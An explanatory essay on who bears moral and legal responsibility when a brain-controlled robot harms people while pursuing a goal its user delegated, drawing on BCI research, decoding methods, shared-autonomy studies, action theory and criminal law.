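# Brain-controlled robots and moral responsibility when a delegated goal goes wrong

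## What is a brain-controlled robot, and what makes someone responsible for harm?

A brain-controlled robot is a robot that a person, its user, commands through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records neural activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Engineers have built such robots mainly for people who cannot move their limbs. Some of the newer robots need little steering because the user picks an outcome and the robot works out the movements that lead to it. If such a robot injures somebody on the way to an outcome the user wanted, it is not obvious whether the user or the designer should answer for the injury. "Designer" here means the people who build, train and sell the interface and the robot.

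In *Neuroblame?* (2018), a post on a blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, Stephen Rainey approached the problem through two stories. He called his method "science fiction prototyping", which means projecting a technology into the near future to anticipate its consequences. In the future he imagines, brain-controlled robots have spread from the clinic into ordinary homes. They do housework and buy groceries while their users do something better, and a practised user might run large numbers of them at once.

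In one story, somebody sends out a brain-controlled robot to kill a rival.

In the other case, Rainey sends his grocery robot out to get food for the evening, thinking only of getting some prosciutto. He doesn't want to hurt anyone, but through lack of foresight he fails to control the robot well enough, and it mows down 40 people at the deli counter in pursuit of his goal.

### What a brain-computer interface does

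BCIs differ in where their electrodes sit. Invasive implants touch the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, while semi-invasive implants lie outside the dura mater, the membrane around it. According to Exame (2026), direct contact with the cortex makes more complex functions possible. The N1 implant, made by the American company Neuralink, is invasive. El Español's *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (2026) describes it as a disc 23 millimetres across, with more than a thousand electrodes on threads thinner than a hair, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, the region that plans voluntary movement.

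A worn BCI avoids surgery. It is usually a cap that records an electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint electrical trace of brain activity at the scalp. Xu Guanghua, who leads a team working with EEG, explains in Xi'an Jiaotong University's *From mind to machine* (2026) that implants give precise signals but risk injury, infection and rejection, and that their signals can degrade over time. Scalp signals are safer and cheaper, but too imprecise to control every small movement easily.

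BCIs can also be active or passive. The user of an active BCI deliberately produces neural activity, for instance by trying to move a paralysed hand, and the device converts it into a command. A passive BCI monitors activity that occurs anyway, such as signs of drowsiness, and the machine adjusts without a command from the user. Most brain-controlled robots use active BCIs, but designers can combine the two. In July 2026 Neuralink showed trial participants driving powered wheelchairs. According to El Español, they deliberately move a cursor over live video from a camera on the chair. Moving it up drives the chair forward, moving it down reverses the chair, and moving it sideways turns the chair. But the chair's speed depends on how hard they concentrate, and if they lose concentration, the cursor returns to the centre and the chair slows to a stop.

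### A trained skill

The user of an active BCI has to learn to produce neural patterns that the device can tell apart. The designer has to fit the decoder, the program that uses neural signals to estimate what the user wants, to that particular brain. Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface technology enables paralyzed art teacher to draw again* (2026) describes how the teacher, a 29-year-old surnamed Deng, trained by following commands on a screen while a motorised exoskeleton guided his hand through the matching movement. A month after surgery he could feed himself, write and draw. Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) reports that another patient in Shanghai controlled a cursor five days after his training began and went on improving.

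With practice, the effort seems to disappear. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's description that participants begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. Zhao Zhengtuo, a researcher in Shanghai, described a corresponding neural change to Fan and Deng for their *Global Times* report, *帮助高位截瘫患者稳定操控智能轮椅与机器狗*. As one of his patients grew more skilled, fewer neurons became active during a task and each contributed more. Zhao compared this to learning a foreign language, where a speaker at first translates in their head and later just talks.

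Rainey objects to calling such devices "thought-controlled", as journalists and some researchers do, because they record the brain and have no access to the mind. A user may think of prosciutto, but the robot responds to a pattern of neural activity that the user has learned to produce, and can produce well or badly whatever the thought behind it. This is true even of practised users, just as an experienced driver no longer thinks about the pedals but still has to press them.

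Anthony Drinkwater, commenting under the post, questioned Rainey's wording. He suspected that talk of "me using my brain" splits a person into a self and a brain that the self operates. He also asked what was so "unnatural" about the neural patterns in question, since riding a bicycle or playing the violin requires unusual patterns too. Rainey accepted the comparison and replied that all of these activities are learned, and that people can do them well or badly and earn praise or criticism for it. He added that his argument needs no position on how mind and brain relate. That seems right, because the argument relies on the observation that operating a BCI is something people do, with more or less skill.

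### How near is the grocery robot?

In December 2025 a team in Shanghai made public a trial of a brain implant in a man who could move only his head and neck after injuring his spinal cord in a fall in 2022. He received the implant, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology had developed with a company, in June 2025. After two to three weeks of training he could work a cursor and a tablet. China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids patients* (2025) reported that he then pressed the team to let him control more than a screen. According to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2025), he steered a smart wheelchair through his neighbourhood and directed a robotic dog to fetch a food delivery. Jin's *China Hails Breakthrough in Mind Control of Smart Wheelchairs, Robot Dogs*,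 citing a video shared by the centre, reported that the dog collected the takeout from his doorstep and also did simple housework.

It is fairly clear that the man, rather than the machine, had to control the wheelchair's movements. According to *Chinese Scientists Make Breakthrough in Invasive Brain-computer Interface Trial* (2025), a report by the broadcaster CGTN on the academy's website, users have to avoid obstacles and make emergency stops in changing surroundings. The team therefore worked to bring the delay between neural signal and command below 100 milliseconds, about half the time an able-bodied person's brain needs to move a limb.

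It is less clear how the man controlled the dog. Zhao told Fan and Deng that moving on to the wheelchair and the dog required continuous, stable control with little delay, as well as decoding "left" and "right". This suggests that the man guided the dog much as he guided the chair. But Xinhua's verb, "directed", would fit equally well if he had given one order and the dog had found its own way. None of these accounts specifies who handled the route, the obstacles or the picking up of the bag. The man may have used process control, in which the user steers each movement, or goal control, in which the user picks an outcome and the machine chooses the movements. A grocery robot that shops while its user is busy with something else needs a good deal of goal control.

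Xu's team in Xi'an reported a clearer example in March 2026, also with a robot dog. The user wears an EEG device and supplies only what Xu calls high-level intentions, such as where to go. The dog's own systems plan the path, avoid moving obstacles and carry out the motion. Xi'an Jiaotong University reports a recognition accuracy above 95 percent and a lag of about one second, and mentions no trial with patients. The system supports 11 basic commands, but the examples given are forward, backward and turning, and the university's description does not explain how a user specifies a destination with such commands.

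A Neuralink prototype allows much richer goals, though it controls a computer rather than a robot. In a 72-hour test at the home of a man who had lost his speech and movement to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, engineers connected his implant to Grok, an AI agent. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), he silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and formulates a task, and Grok then takes over the computer's operating system to carry it out. The task is a delegated goal, an outcome that the user hands over together with any limits he states. The evidence for the prototype is thin. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) reports that the company tried the new functions with a single participant and has published no detailed figures on their accuracy or reliability.

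The parts of Rainey's grocery robot exist separately. One team has a robot dog that fetches food, another has one that finds its own way, and a company has an interface that accepts an errand in words. None of these groups reports having sent a robot alone into a crowded shop. The Shanghai hospital that took part in the academy's trial has gone somewhat beyond robot dogs. Its president told Gao Yang (2025), in *加载大脑外挂 重建生命链接*, that a patient with a different implant could control a humanoid robot.

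Brain implants have also begun to move from trials to the market. In January 2026, Exame reported that China had not authorised any invasive BCI for sale. By July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first person in the world to receive a commercially approved implant. In People's Daily Online's *Brain-computer interface technology sees broader application, benefiting patients*, Zhao explained that his team intends to connect its interface to ordinary household robots and hopes to make this as easy as using Bluetooth or a computer mouse. If the team succeeds, the interface and the robot may come from different firms, and "the designer" would then refer to several companies that each know only part of the system.

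### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People use the word "responsible" in at least three senses, and the grocery story pulls them apart.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought a harm about. A gale that drops a roof tile on a parked car is causally responsible for the dent, but nobody blames the gale. Harms also have many causes, so listing them does not settle whom to blame. The causes of the injuries at the deli counter would include the user's neural activity, the decoder's estimate, the robot's navigation software and how full the shop was that evening.

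Moral responsibility here concerns whether someone deserves blame. A man who promises to drive a friend to hospital and then doesn't bother deserves some blame, even though no court would hold him liable.

Legal responsibility concerns whether a court may punish somebody or make them pay. Criminal courts usually look for a guilty act (*actus reus*) together with a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Civil courts, which award compensation, often require less. For example, an employer may have to pay for damage a delivery driver causes at work, even though the employer did nothing wrong. Rainey notes that the user of the grocery robot seems to lack both elements of a crime, having neither intended the harm nor physically carried it out, even though the user controlled its cause. It is also unclear whether the user acted at all, because the law tends to define action as "willed bodily movement". In *When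 Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu want to broaden that definition.

### Control, foreseeability and intention

In judging moral responsibility, people usually examine three things.

A person has control when they could have made things go otherwise. A bus passenger who falls against her neighbour when the driver brakes hard has done nothing blameworthy, but one who shoves her way to the door has. Control comes in degrees, and a person may have had it earlier, even if they lacked it when the harm happened. The passenger who fell, for example, may have ignored a handrail a moment before. With a robot, several people share control. The user chooses the errand and may be able to stop it, but the designer decided long before what the robot does when a person stands in its path.

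Foreseeability is about what the person could have known. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest with a nut allergy is at fault if the guest mentioned the allergy last week, but unlucky if the guest never mentioned it. The usual standard is whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, meaning that the person could fairly be expected to foresee it at the time, not just that they were able to. Anyone who has read Rainey can imagine a robot ploughing through a queue, but whether a particular user should have expected it depends on what the designer told her and what she saw the robot do in training.

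Intention is what the person was trying to bring about. Someone who accidentally treads on a stranger's foot in a crowded lift may cause as much pain as someone who stamps on it on purpose, but we blame the second person far more. In the assassin story the goal is the death, while in the grocery story the goal is to get ham. An innocent goal does not always excuse someone, since a cyclist who rides into a pedestrian while reading a text message is still to blame. Onlookers can see what the cyclist was doing, but the user of a BCI may be lying still, and anyone who wants to know what she intended has to rely on her own account and on a decoder's estimate of what her neurons were doing.

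## How does a goal get from the brain to the robot, and where can it go wrong?

A BCI's electrodes pick up small changes in voltage, and several programs turn these into a goal, a plan and then a movement. *Evaluating a Semiautonomous Brain-Computer Interface* lists the usual stages as recording the signal, filtering out noise, extracting features, classifying them and controlling the device. Under goal control, the robot also has to plan its movements.

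### One command from start to finish

*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that a person in an EEG cap directs to do small jobs at a table. The system divides a goal, such as pouring tea, into what object to use, how to use it and where.

To find out which object she means, a vision program detects the objects in a camera image and makes each one flicker on her screen at its own rate, between 6 and 10 times a second. She looks at the teapot for ten seconds. Her visual cortex responds in time with the object she is looking at, so the teapot's rate becomes stronger in the EEG. The decoder compares the recording with a reference wave for each rate and picks the best match.

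The screen then shows up to four skills, one of which is pouring. She selects a skill by imagining moving her left hand, right hand or legs, or by resting, while the system records three seconds of EEG. The decoder can tell these four states apart only after a ten-minute calibration on her brain. Imagining a leg movement is unrelated to pouring tea, which illustrates why Rainey objected to the term "thought-controlled". Finally, she uses the same imagined movements to steer a cursor to the place where the arm should act. She can confirm or reject a selection by tensing her jaw.

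The arm has a library of ready-made skills, such as picking up an object or moving to a point, and her selections specify which object or point. When the arm reaches for the teapot, the software computes a path from the gripper's current position to the target, and a controller moves the arm along it from point to point. She chooses where the path ends, and the designer's software determines the rest. Each of the three tasks in the trial needed four to six skills, so a whole task took several rounds of this process.

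The trial had one healthy participant. The decoder identified the right object 88 percent of the time and the right skill 61 percent. Guessing among the four skills would give 25 percent. If the errors were independent, both selections would be right about 54 percent of the time. The system detected the jaw signal correctly every time, so the participant could reliably reject the decoder's mistakes before the arm moved. But that signal comes from a muscle, so someone whose paralysis extends to the face could not use it.

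The system can also propose a goal. After a single demonstration, a vision-language model (a program trained on images and text) examines the table and suggests the next object and skill. Its suggestions were right 94 percent of the time in offline tests and 83 percent of the time during the tasks. Another program suggests the exact point. Kim and colleagues report its accuracy during the tasks as 67 percent in one part of their paper and 79 percent in another. On average the suggestions saved the participant some time, though pouring tea took 12.6 minutes with them and 8.9 without. They also change where the goal comes from, because a user who accepts a suggestion is agreeing to a goal the machine proposed, which may be wrong.

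### Setting a goal and carrying it out

NOIR 2.0 uses goal control for the arm but process control for the cursor, which the user has to steer all the way. Most brain-controlled arms have also used process control. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *NI-ACT* that the decoder usually estimates at every instant how fast and in which direction the arm should move. This gives the user detailed control, but every approach, correction and grasp has to pass through the neural signal, so the decoder's errors directly affect the arm's path. Under goal control, a decoding error can send the arm to the wrong place, but it cannot make the arm wobble on the way.

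*When Thinking is Doing* connects these two kinds of control to a distinction in Shepherd's *Conscious Control over Action* (2015). Executive control is about having the right plan, while implementational control is about carrying it out. Someone who wants a cup of coffee may keep the same goal while their reach and grip change with the cup's position. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu point out that a designer can give the user of a prosthetic hand good control in two ways. The decoder can read the details of the movement, such as reach and grasp, or it can read the goal of getting the cup and leave the movement to a "smart" hand. Designers can also combine the two.

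Shepherd counts more than the initial choice of a goal as executive control. People's goals are often open-ended, so they have to fill in the details as they go, watch how the plan is working and revise it when circumstances change. In his example of a swordfight between Peter and Hook, Peter's lunges and sidesteps are implementational. But Peter may also have to change his strategy, or give up on defeating Hook to protect an innocent bystander, and these decisions are executive. So it isn't quite right to say that under goal control the user has all the executive control and the robot has all the implementational control.

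A grocery robot has to do some of this too. "Get ham" does not settle which shop to visit, which packet to take or whether to wait behind other customers. If the user is busy elsewhere, the robot fills in these details according to its designer's software, and nobody revises the plan unless the designer built in a way to do so. Rainey's robot reaches the deli counter, so its implementation works up to a point, but it lacks Peter's ability to drop a goal because someone is in the way.

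The user of a smart device may not fully control even the initial goal. According to *When Thinking is Doing*, the decoder also has to interpret executive control, and the user has no say in how it does so.

When we raise an arm, we notice how the movement is going and can change it. A defender of goal control could reply that we delegate most of our movements anyway, since we are unaware of most of the muscles we use, an observation by Steinert and colleagues that *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* quotes. But Shepherd argues that a person's intentions also affect what feedback they use. Someone saying a sentence listens to their own voice if they want to pronounce it clearly, but watches the listener's face if they want to shock them. Similarly, a shopper who wants ham without hurting anyone watches the people around her, but a robot that receives only "ham" gets no such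 guidance from its user.

### Working out what the user wants

Neural signals are noisy, so a decoder can seldom be certain of the goal. Many systems therefore estimate how probable each possible goal is. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which combines what the system expected beforehand with what the new signal suggests:

P(goal | signal) = P(signal | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(signal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the signal arrives. A designer might base it on what the user has asked for before. P(signal | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this signal if the user wants that goal. P(goal | signal) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the signal arrives. To find P(signal), the system multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood and adds the results.

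In an invented example, a robot can bring its user water, a phone or a kettle. She usually asks for water and hardly ever for the kettle. This time she wants the kettle, and her neural signal fits the kettle best.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Phone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Kettle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

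The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each of them by 0.30 gives the posteriors. Water has the highest, at 0.40, so a robot that acts on the most probable goal brings water. The calculation is correct and the decoder read the signal well, but the robot gets it wrong because the user wanted something unusual and her habits counted for more in the calculation than her signal. By the same calculation, the robot has a 60 percent chance of being wrong when it sets off. The designer could have it ask for confirmation when the most probable goal is this uncertain.

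Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that methods of this kind are easy to interpret but depend heavily on accurate models and priors. A second reading, independent of the first and with the same likelihoods, would raise the posterior for the kettle to about 0.61 and lower the one for water to about 0.18. Some designers collect repeated evidence. In *User Evaluation of a Shared Robot Control System*, the user looks at an object for two seconds and then imagines a movement that stands for an action. The system waits until the decoder has predicted the same movement five times, then displays the action for the user to accept or reject.

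More readings do not help with every kind of error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that always act on the goal currently estimated to be most probable. In its experiments, "regret" is how much farther a robot is from the right target than a robot given the goal from the start, added up over time. If every goal produces its own distribution of decoder outputs, the robot eventually identifies the right one and the total regret stays below a fixed limit. But if two goals produce the same distribution, the robot can never distinguish them, and regret keeps growing for as long as the task lasts. This can happen even with a decoder that is right 90 percent of the time overall.

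To test this, they simulated five decoders that each picked the right one of four goals half the time but differed in which goals they confused. Total regret ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. They also compared two decoders on real EEG recordings from one person. Both were right 35.1 percent of the time on the data used for the comparison, but on fresh data one had 9.6 times as much regret as the other. Their accuracies also differed on the fresh data (48.3 and 34.7 percent), which makes this second result harder to interpret. Still, the simulation shows that a decoder can have a serious weakness that its accuracy figure doesn't reveal. This matters a great deal for safety, because confusing "stop" with "go" can be much more dangerous than confusing tea with coffee. Regret is also an incomplete measure, since it counts distance from the target but not whatever the robot hits on the way.

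### Mixing the user's commands with the robot's

The user and the robot can also control a movement at the same time. In policy blending, the movement is a weighted mix of what the user commands and what the robot would do by itself. Farhadi and colleagues give the usual formula, here with the subscripts in plain words:

u(final) = (1 − α) × u(user) + α × u(robot)

Each u is a command, such as a speed in some direction. The number α ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does.

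Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot has selected the water on the left as the goal, while the user steers towards the kettle on the right. Each commands a speed of 10 centimetres a second, and α is 0.7. The user contributes 3 centimetres a second to the right and the robot 7 to the left, so her steering slows the arm to 4 centimetres a second, but it still moves left.

In many systems α varies. Farhadi and colleagues explain that it may depend on how near an obstacle is or how confident the system is about the user's goal, and more confidence usually means more control for the robot. This works when the robot is right, but when it is confident about the wrong goal, the user has the least influence when she most needs it, unless the system also treats her resistance as evidence that it has misjudged the goal. Blending can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If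 the user steers left of a shopper and the robot steers equally far right, an equal mix heads straight at the shopper.

There is some evidence that blending helps. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) applied it to grasping with a robotic arm in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*. But blending also makes it harder to tell who did what. After an accident, an investigator would need a record of both commands and of α at each moment to know how much the user contributed to the movement.

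### An AI copilot

Control can also pass back and forth between user and machine. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this with a robotic arm above a table in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). A participant in an EEG cap steered the arm towards one of four blocks. A camera and an object-recognition program located the blocks and the four crosses where the participant could place them. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross, the copilot took over and picked up or placed the block.

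In one task, four participants had to put a given block on a given cross, with and without the copilot. The numbers show successful trials.

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot helped all four participants, but the person who most needed it still failed in 22 of 32 trials. Their results may also overstate how well such a system would work for other people. The team evaluated two more paralysed people for a day each, but excluded them because their EEG did not show clear enough differences between attempted leg movements. Lee and colleagues point out that those two might have been able to control a BCI with other mental tasks.

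A longer task, in which the participants moved four blocks in a set order, seems to have gone much better. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the paralysed participant could not complete it without the copilot but had a 93 percent success rate with it. Participants probably did better partly because they could pick up a misplaced block and move it to the right cross, whereas the single-block trial ended as soon as they put the block down anywhere. Someone using a robot around other people will not always be able to correct a mistake this way, because some mistakes cause injuries that a second attempt cannot undo.

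The study also includes a small example of a misread goal. In the paralysed participant's first four trials of the longer task, the copilot used a stricter rule based on both the arm's position and the direction the participant was steering. Twice the arm failed to place a block on a cross it had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. The simpler distance rule has a weakness too, because it relies on nearness to identify what the user wants. This works on a table where the blocks are at least 12 centimetres apart, but on a crowded kitchen counter, an arm reaching for the salt might pick up other objects it passed.

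For safety, Lee and colleagues confined the arm to a six-sided area of the table. This is a default constraint, a limit that applies without the participant having to specify it before each movement. But such a boundary protects only people outside it, and would not protect somebody who reached in to move a block.

### Reading the goal only once

NI-ACT goes further towards goal control. A decoder reads a brief stretch of neural activity once, before the arm moves, and turns it into a code that represents the goal and then stays fixed. A second program, which Li and colleagues trained on 207 demonstrations of grasping, receives this code along with images from two cameras and the positions of the arm's joints. It plans a short series of movements, carries them out and plans again about every half second until it has lifted an object or run out of time.

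The neural activity came from existing recordings of monkeys reaching for targets with their own arms, and the robot arm was simulated. Li and colleagues matched the two by direction, so a recording of a monkey reaching up and to the left was paired with a cube up and to the left of the simulated arm.

The researchers had to make sure the arm was following the neural signal. If the training scenes had always made the right cube obvious, the program could have learned to succeed without using the signal. So each scene contained three cubes, and in training each cube was the target once. Someone who saw only the scene would have had a one-in-three chance of guessing the target.

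With the right signal, the arm lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 new scenes and never lifted a wrong one. Li and colleagues then kept the scenes the same but substituted a recording of a reach in another direction, and the arm lifted the intended cube in 0 of 30. In 14 scenes the substituted signal pointed to an empty spot, so failure was certain. In the other 16, which are more informative, the arm followed the substituted signal towards another cube 13 times and lifted nothing 3 times. This is strong evidence that the signal determined which cube the arm went for. It also shows how completely such a robot depends on that one reading, because after a wrong one it keeps correcting its movements towards the wrong cube.

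The result of 27 out of 30 somewhat overstates the arm's reliability. When Li and colleagues used other recordings of the same directions in the same scenes, the arm succeeded 21 and 23 times out of 30. In a larger set of 132 scenes, which included the original 30, it succeeded in 107, or 81 percent.

In most of the failures, the arm headed for the right cube but didn't manage to lift it. Surprisingly, its success at lifting depended partly on the neural signal, even though the signal carries no information about how to grasp. Li and colleagues compared signals from the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, with signals from the primary motor cortex, which is more closely involved in carrying them out. In the 114 scenes where both signals gave the right direction, the arm lifted the cube 91 times with the premotor signal but only 63 times with the motor signal. A decoder can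 therefore identify the goal correctly and still pass it on in a form that makes the robot clumsier. This comparison rests on one recording session with one monkey.

The decoder can also read the goal before any movement begins. In recordings from a second monkey, Li and colleagues used only the half second before the cue to move, when the animal already knew the target but had not moved. The simulated arm approached the correct cube in 29 of 30 scenes and lifted it in 20.

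The monkeys never saw the robot arm in any of these tests, so they could not notice a mistake or change their minds. The signal conveyed only a direction, and the scenes contained only a few cubes, with no obstacles or people. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with process control, so they do not claim that reading a goal once is better than steering. They plan to test the method with participants who can change their goal partway through.

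Neural signals also drift over time, which would be another difficulty for a home robot. When Li and colleagues trained a decoder on three recording sessions and tested it on a fourth, its accuracy was between 71 and 87 percent, compared with 91 to 99 percent within a session. They conclude that users would need a brief calibration every day. However, Robin Marks, writing for the University of California, San Francisco, described a paralysed man whose interface with a robotic arm worked for seven months without adjustment, because its AI model adapted to gradual changes in his brain activity.

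### When does a plan become a command?

Li and colleagues suggest that an interface for people who cannot move could act as soon as the user forms an intention. This would make the robot respond sooner, but people form many intentions that they do not want to act on yet.

*When Thinking is Doing* gives the example of someone who is reading a newspaper and means to make coffee later. This is a distal intention, a plan to do something in the future. When the reader puts the paper down and gets up, they have a proximal intention, an intention to do something now. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu call whatever makes the difference the "I" (for "implementational") factor. They accept that neuroscientists have learned something about the brain activity involved in wanting to move. But they argue that this covers only one kind of case, and that nobody knows in general what distinguishes having a plan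 from starting to carry it out. They conclude that there is a limit to how much control a BCI can give its user, however skilled the user becomes.

NI-ACT does not raise that ceiling. A cue told the monkeys when to move, and the simulated arm started when the researchers ran the program. The decoder had to identify which target the monkey was preparing to reach for, but it never had to detect whether the monkey had decided to move, as it would for a person at home with no researcher to supply the cue.

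The problem is worse if the user commands an action by imagining it. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* describes a chess player who moves a pawn to d3 on a computer by imagining the move. But chess players constantly imagine moves to see whether they are good. If the player's brain activity is similar enough in both cases, the computer may play a move that he was about to reject.

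Designers can avoid part of the problem by requiring a separate signal to start. In NOIR 2.0, the user gives this signal by tensing her jaw, so the decoder does not have to find the "I" factor in her brain. The ceiling therefore applies mainly to systems that try to read the decision to act from the same activity as the goal. But a separate signal takes time and effort, and Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu worry that extra steps could overburden users and prevent them from acting quickly.

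### Six faults

Something can go wrong at each stage between the user's brain and the robot's movement, and several faults may contribute to the same accident.

1. Unintended trigger. The robot acts on neural activity that the user did not produce as a command. *When Thinking is Doing* imagines a man called Bob whose robotic arm punches someone during an argument. An image of a punch may have come into his head against his will, or the decoder may have mistaken some other signal for a command.

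2. Misread goal. The user gives a command, but the system settles on a different outcome. The user who wanted the kettle and got water is an example. The cause may be a noisy signal, a decoder that confuses two goals, or a prior that gives too much weight to the user's habits.

3. Plan taken for a command. The system identifies the goal correctly, but the user has not decided to pursue it yet. A grocery robot might leave for the shop while its user is still wondering what to have for dinner. This fault may be hard to prove afterwards, because the decoder's records would show a goal that the user really did have in mind.

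4. Incomplete goal. The user gives a command and the system reads it correctly, but neither the command nor the robot's default constraints rule out a harmful way of carrying it out. Rainey's ham errand fits best here, since nothing in the goal or the robot kept it from driving through the queue.

5. Faulty execution. The goal and its limits are adequate, but the robot fails to carry them out. A gripper might drop a kettle of boiling water, or a camera might miss a child whom the robot would otherwise have avoided.

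6. Unforeseeable surroundings. The interface and the robot work as they should, but something happens that neither the user nor the designer could fairly be expected to foresee. A shelf might collapse and throw a customer into the robot's path too late for it to stop. A crowd at the deli counter before dinner would not count, since anyone who sends a robot to a shop should expect to find people there.

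## Does a user who only thinks a command perform an action?

A criminal court normally has to find that a person did something before it considers whether they were careless or malicious, but the user of a grocery robot may have been lying still the whole time.

Imagining something is not an act under American or German law, according to *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018). The Model Penal Code, a template for the criminal laws of many American states, defines an act as "a bodily movement" and treats reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep as involuntary. German legal scholars similarly define an act as a bodily movement that the will controls.

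Courts cannot broaden the definition of an action, because they may not punish conduct that no law covers. So someone who deliberately sent a brain-controlled robot to kill a rival might escape punishment. Steinert and colleagues consider this unfair to victims and say it would give lawmakers a strong reason to ban BCIs, since they hold that introducing a new risk is justifiable only if someone takes responsibility for any resulting harm.

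In some cases, the user might instead be liable for failing to stop the robot, if she could have, or for negligently using the BCI in the first place. But it would be odd to convict a user who sent a robot assassin merely of failing to call it off. *Neurobionic Revenge Porn and the Criminal Law*, which applies actual legislation to a hypothetical crime, similarly argues that criminal law has traditionally covered bodily actions, omissions and certain kinds of status (being something rather than doing something), and that acting through a BCI is none of these.

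The bodily definition also makes liability depend on the hardware. A user of NOIR 2.0 confirms her selections by tensing her jaw, which is a willed bodily movement and so counts as an act. Under the same definition, someone who confirmed the same task by imagining a movement would not have acted.

### What makes an event an action

Young, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Action*, recalls Wittgenstein's question of what is left of raising my arm if I subtract the arm's going up. BCIs raise the further question of whether what is left can be an action by itself.

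According to the causal theory of action, an event is an action if the person's mental states caused it in the right way and also give a reason for it. Suppose a user wants ham and intends to send her robot for some. Because of this intention, she imagines moving her hand, and the robot leaves. Steinert and colleagues conclude that she has acted. Donald Davidson, who founded the theory, identified actions with bodily movements, but Steinert and colleagues argue that the theory does not require this. They reach the same conclusion using Jennifer Hornsby's rival theory, which holds that an action is an attempt to do something, whether or not the body moves.

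Passive BCIs, by contrast, respond to mental states that the user is not using to give commands. If a wheelchair slows down because its BCI detects that the user's attention has wandered, the slowing is not his action, because no intention of his caused it.

The words "in the right way" exclude cases like this one. Bob intends to shoot the sheriff, but the thought makes him so nervous that his finger cramps and pulls the trigger. His intention caused the shot, but he doesn't seem to have performed the action of shooting, because he had no control over his finger.

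Steinert and colleagues distinguish executory control (giving the command to start), guidance control (steering what happens afterwards) and veto control (being able to stop it). They suggest that an action needs executory or guidance control. Under goal control, the user has no guidance control, but she acts because she gives the command. If a robot predicted that she wanted ham and set off without a command, and she could only call it back, they would not count its departure as her action. They compare this to the hand movements people make in conversation without noticing. People could take control of those movements at any time, but this isn't enough to make them actions.

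Steinert and colleagues also raise the possibility of an interface that responds to judgements. Some philosophers hold that people do not judge things intentionally. On this view, a robot that left as soon as its user judged that the ham had run out would be responding to a judgement she never decided to make. They knew of no BCI that worked like this.

Steinert and colleagues suggest that users of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) may come closer than other people to starting their actions consciously. Benjamin Libet's experiments suggested that brain activity preparing a movement begins before people are aware of deciding to move, which led some to doubt that conscious decisions start anything. Steinert and colleagues reply that this preparatory activity cannot set off a BCI, because the device responds only to a deliberate mental act. But whether that is true depends on the decoder. Li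 and colleagues decoded a monkey's target from activity in the half second before its cue to move. A BCI that acted on such activity could start a robot on an errand before the user had consciously decided on it.

### Acting by doing something else

Philosophers call an action basic if a person does not do it by doing something else. Raising an arm is usually basic, while driving a car is non-basic, because people do it by turning a wheel and pressing pedals. Steinert and colleagues argue that every action through an active BCI is non-basic, since the user makes the device move by imagining a movement. On this view, reaching for a glass with a brain-controlled arm is non-basic, even though reaching for it with one's own arm is basic. They say the same of interfaces like the flickering screen in NOIR 2.0, where the user directs her attention to an object.

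This is convincing for NOIR 2.0, where the user imagines moving a leg to make a robot pour tea, but it is less clear for practised users. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* also treats the imagining as the basic act, but it quotes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as saying that he would just stare somewhere on the screen to move the cursor. Perhaps he still performs a separate mental act without noticing it, like an experienced driver pressing the pedals. But a driver can still press a pedal when the engine is off, and it is harder to say what Arbaugh would be doing with the implant off.

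Whether an action is basic makes little difference to blame by itself. People shoot each other by pulling triggers, and doing it that way doesn't excuse them. *When Thinking is Doing* puts more weight on what the user attends to. Someone catching a ball thinks about the ball, but someone with a brain-controlled arm may have to repeat "right, right, right" to herself, which is more like learning to catch with a net. She may be attending mainly to controlling the device, and only indirectly to the catch. With goal control, the user can think about the ham again, but she no longer has any part in getting it.

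### Should the law widen its definition?

Existing law might already cover some BCI actions. Steinert and colleagues propose treating a prosthetic limb as a "quasi-bodily device", so that its movements count as movements of the user's body. Oddly, a completely paralysed person who used one would then legally have moved her body. They don't think the idea extends to a machine located away from the user. A military drone may also be far from its pilot, but the pilot moves a joystick by hand, which is a bodily movement. Under current law, courts could therefore count a punch with a brain-controlled arm as an act, but not sending out a grocery robot by thought.

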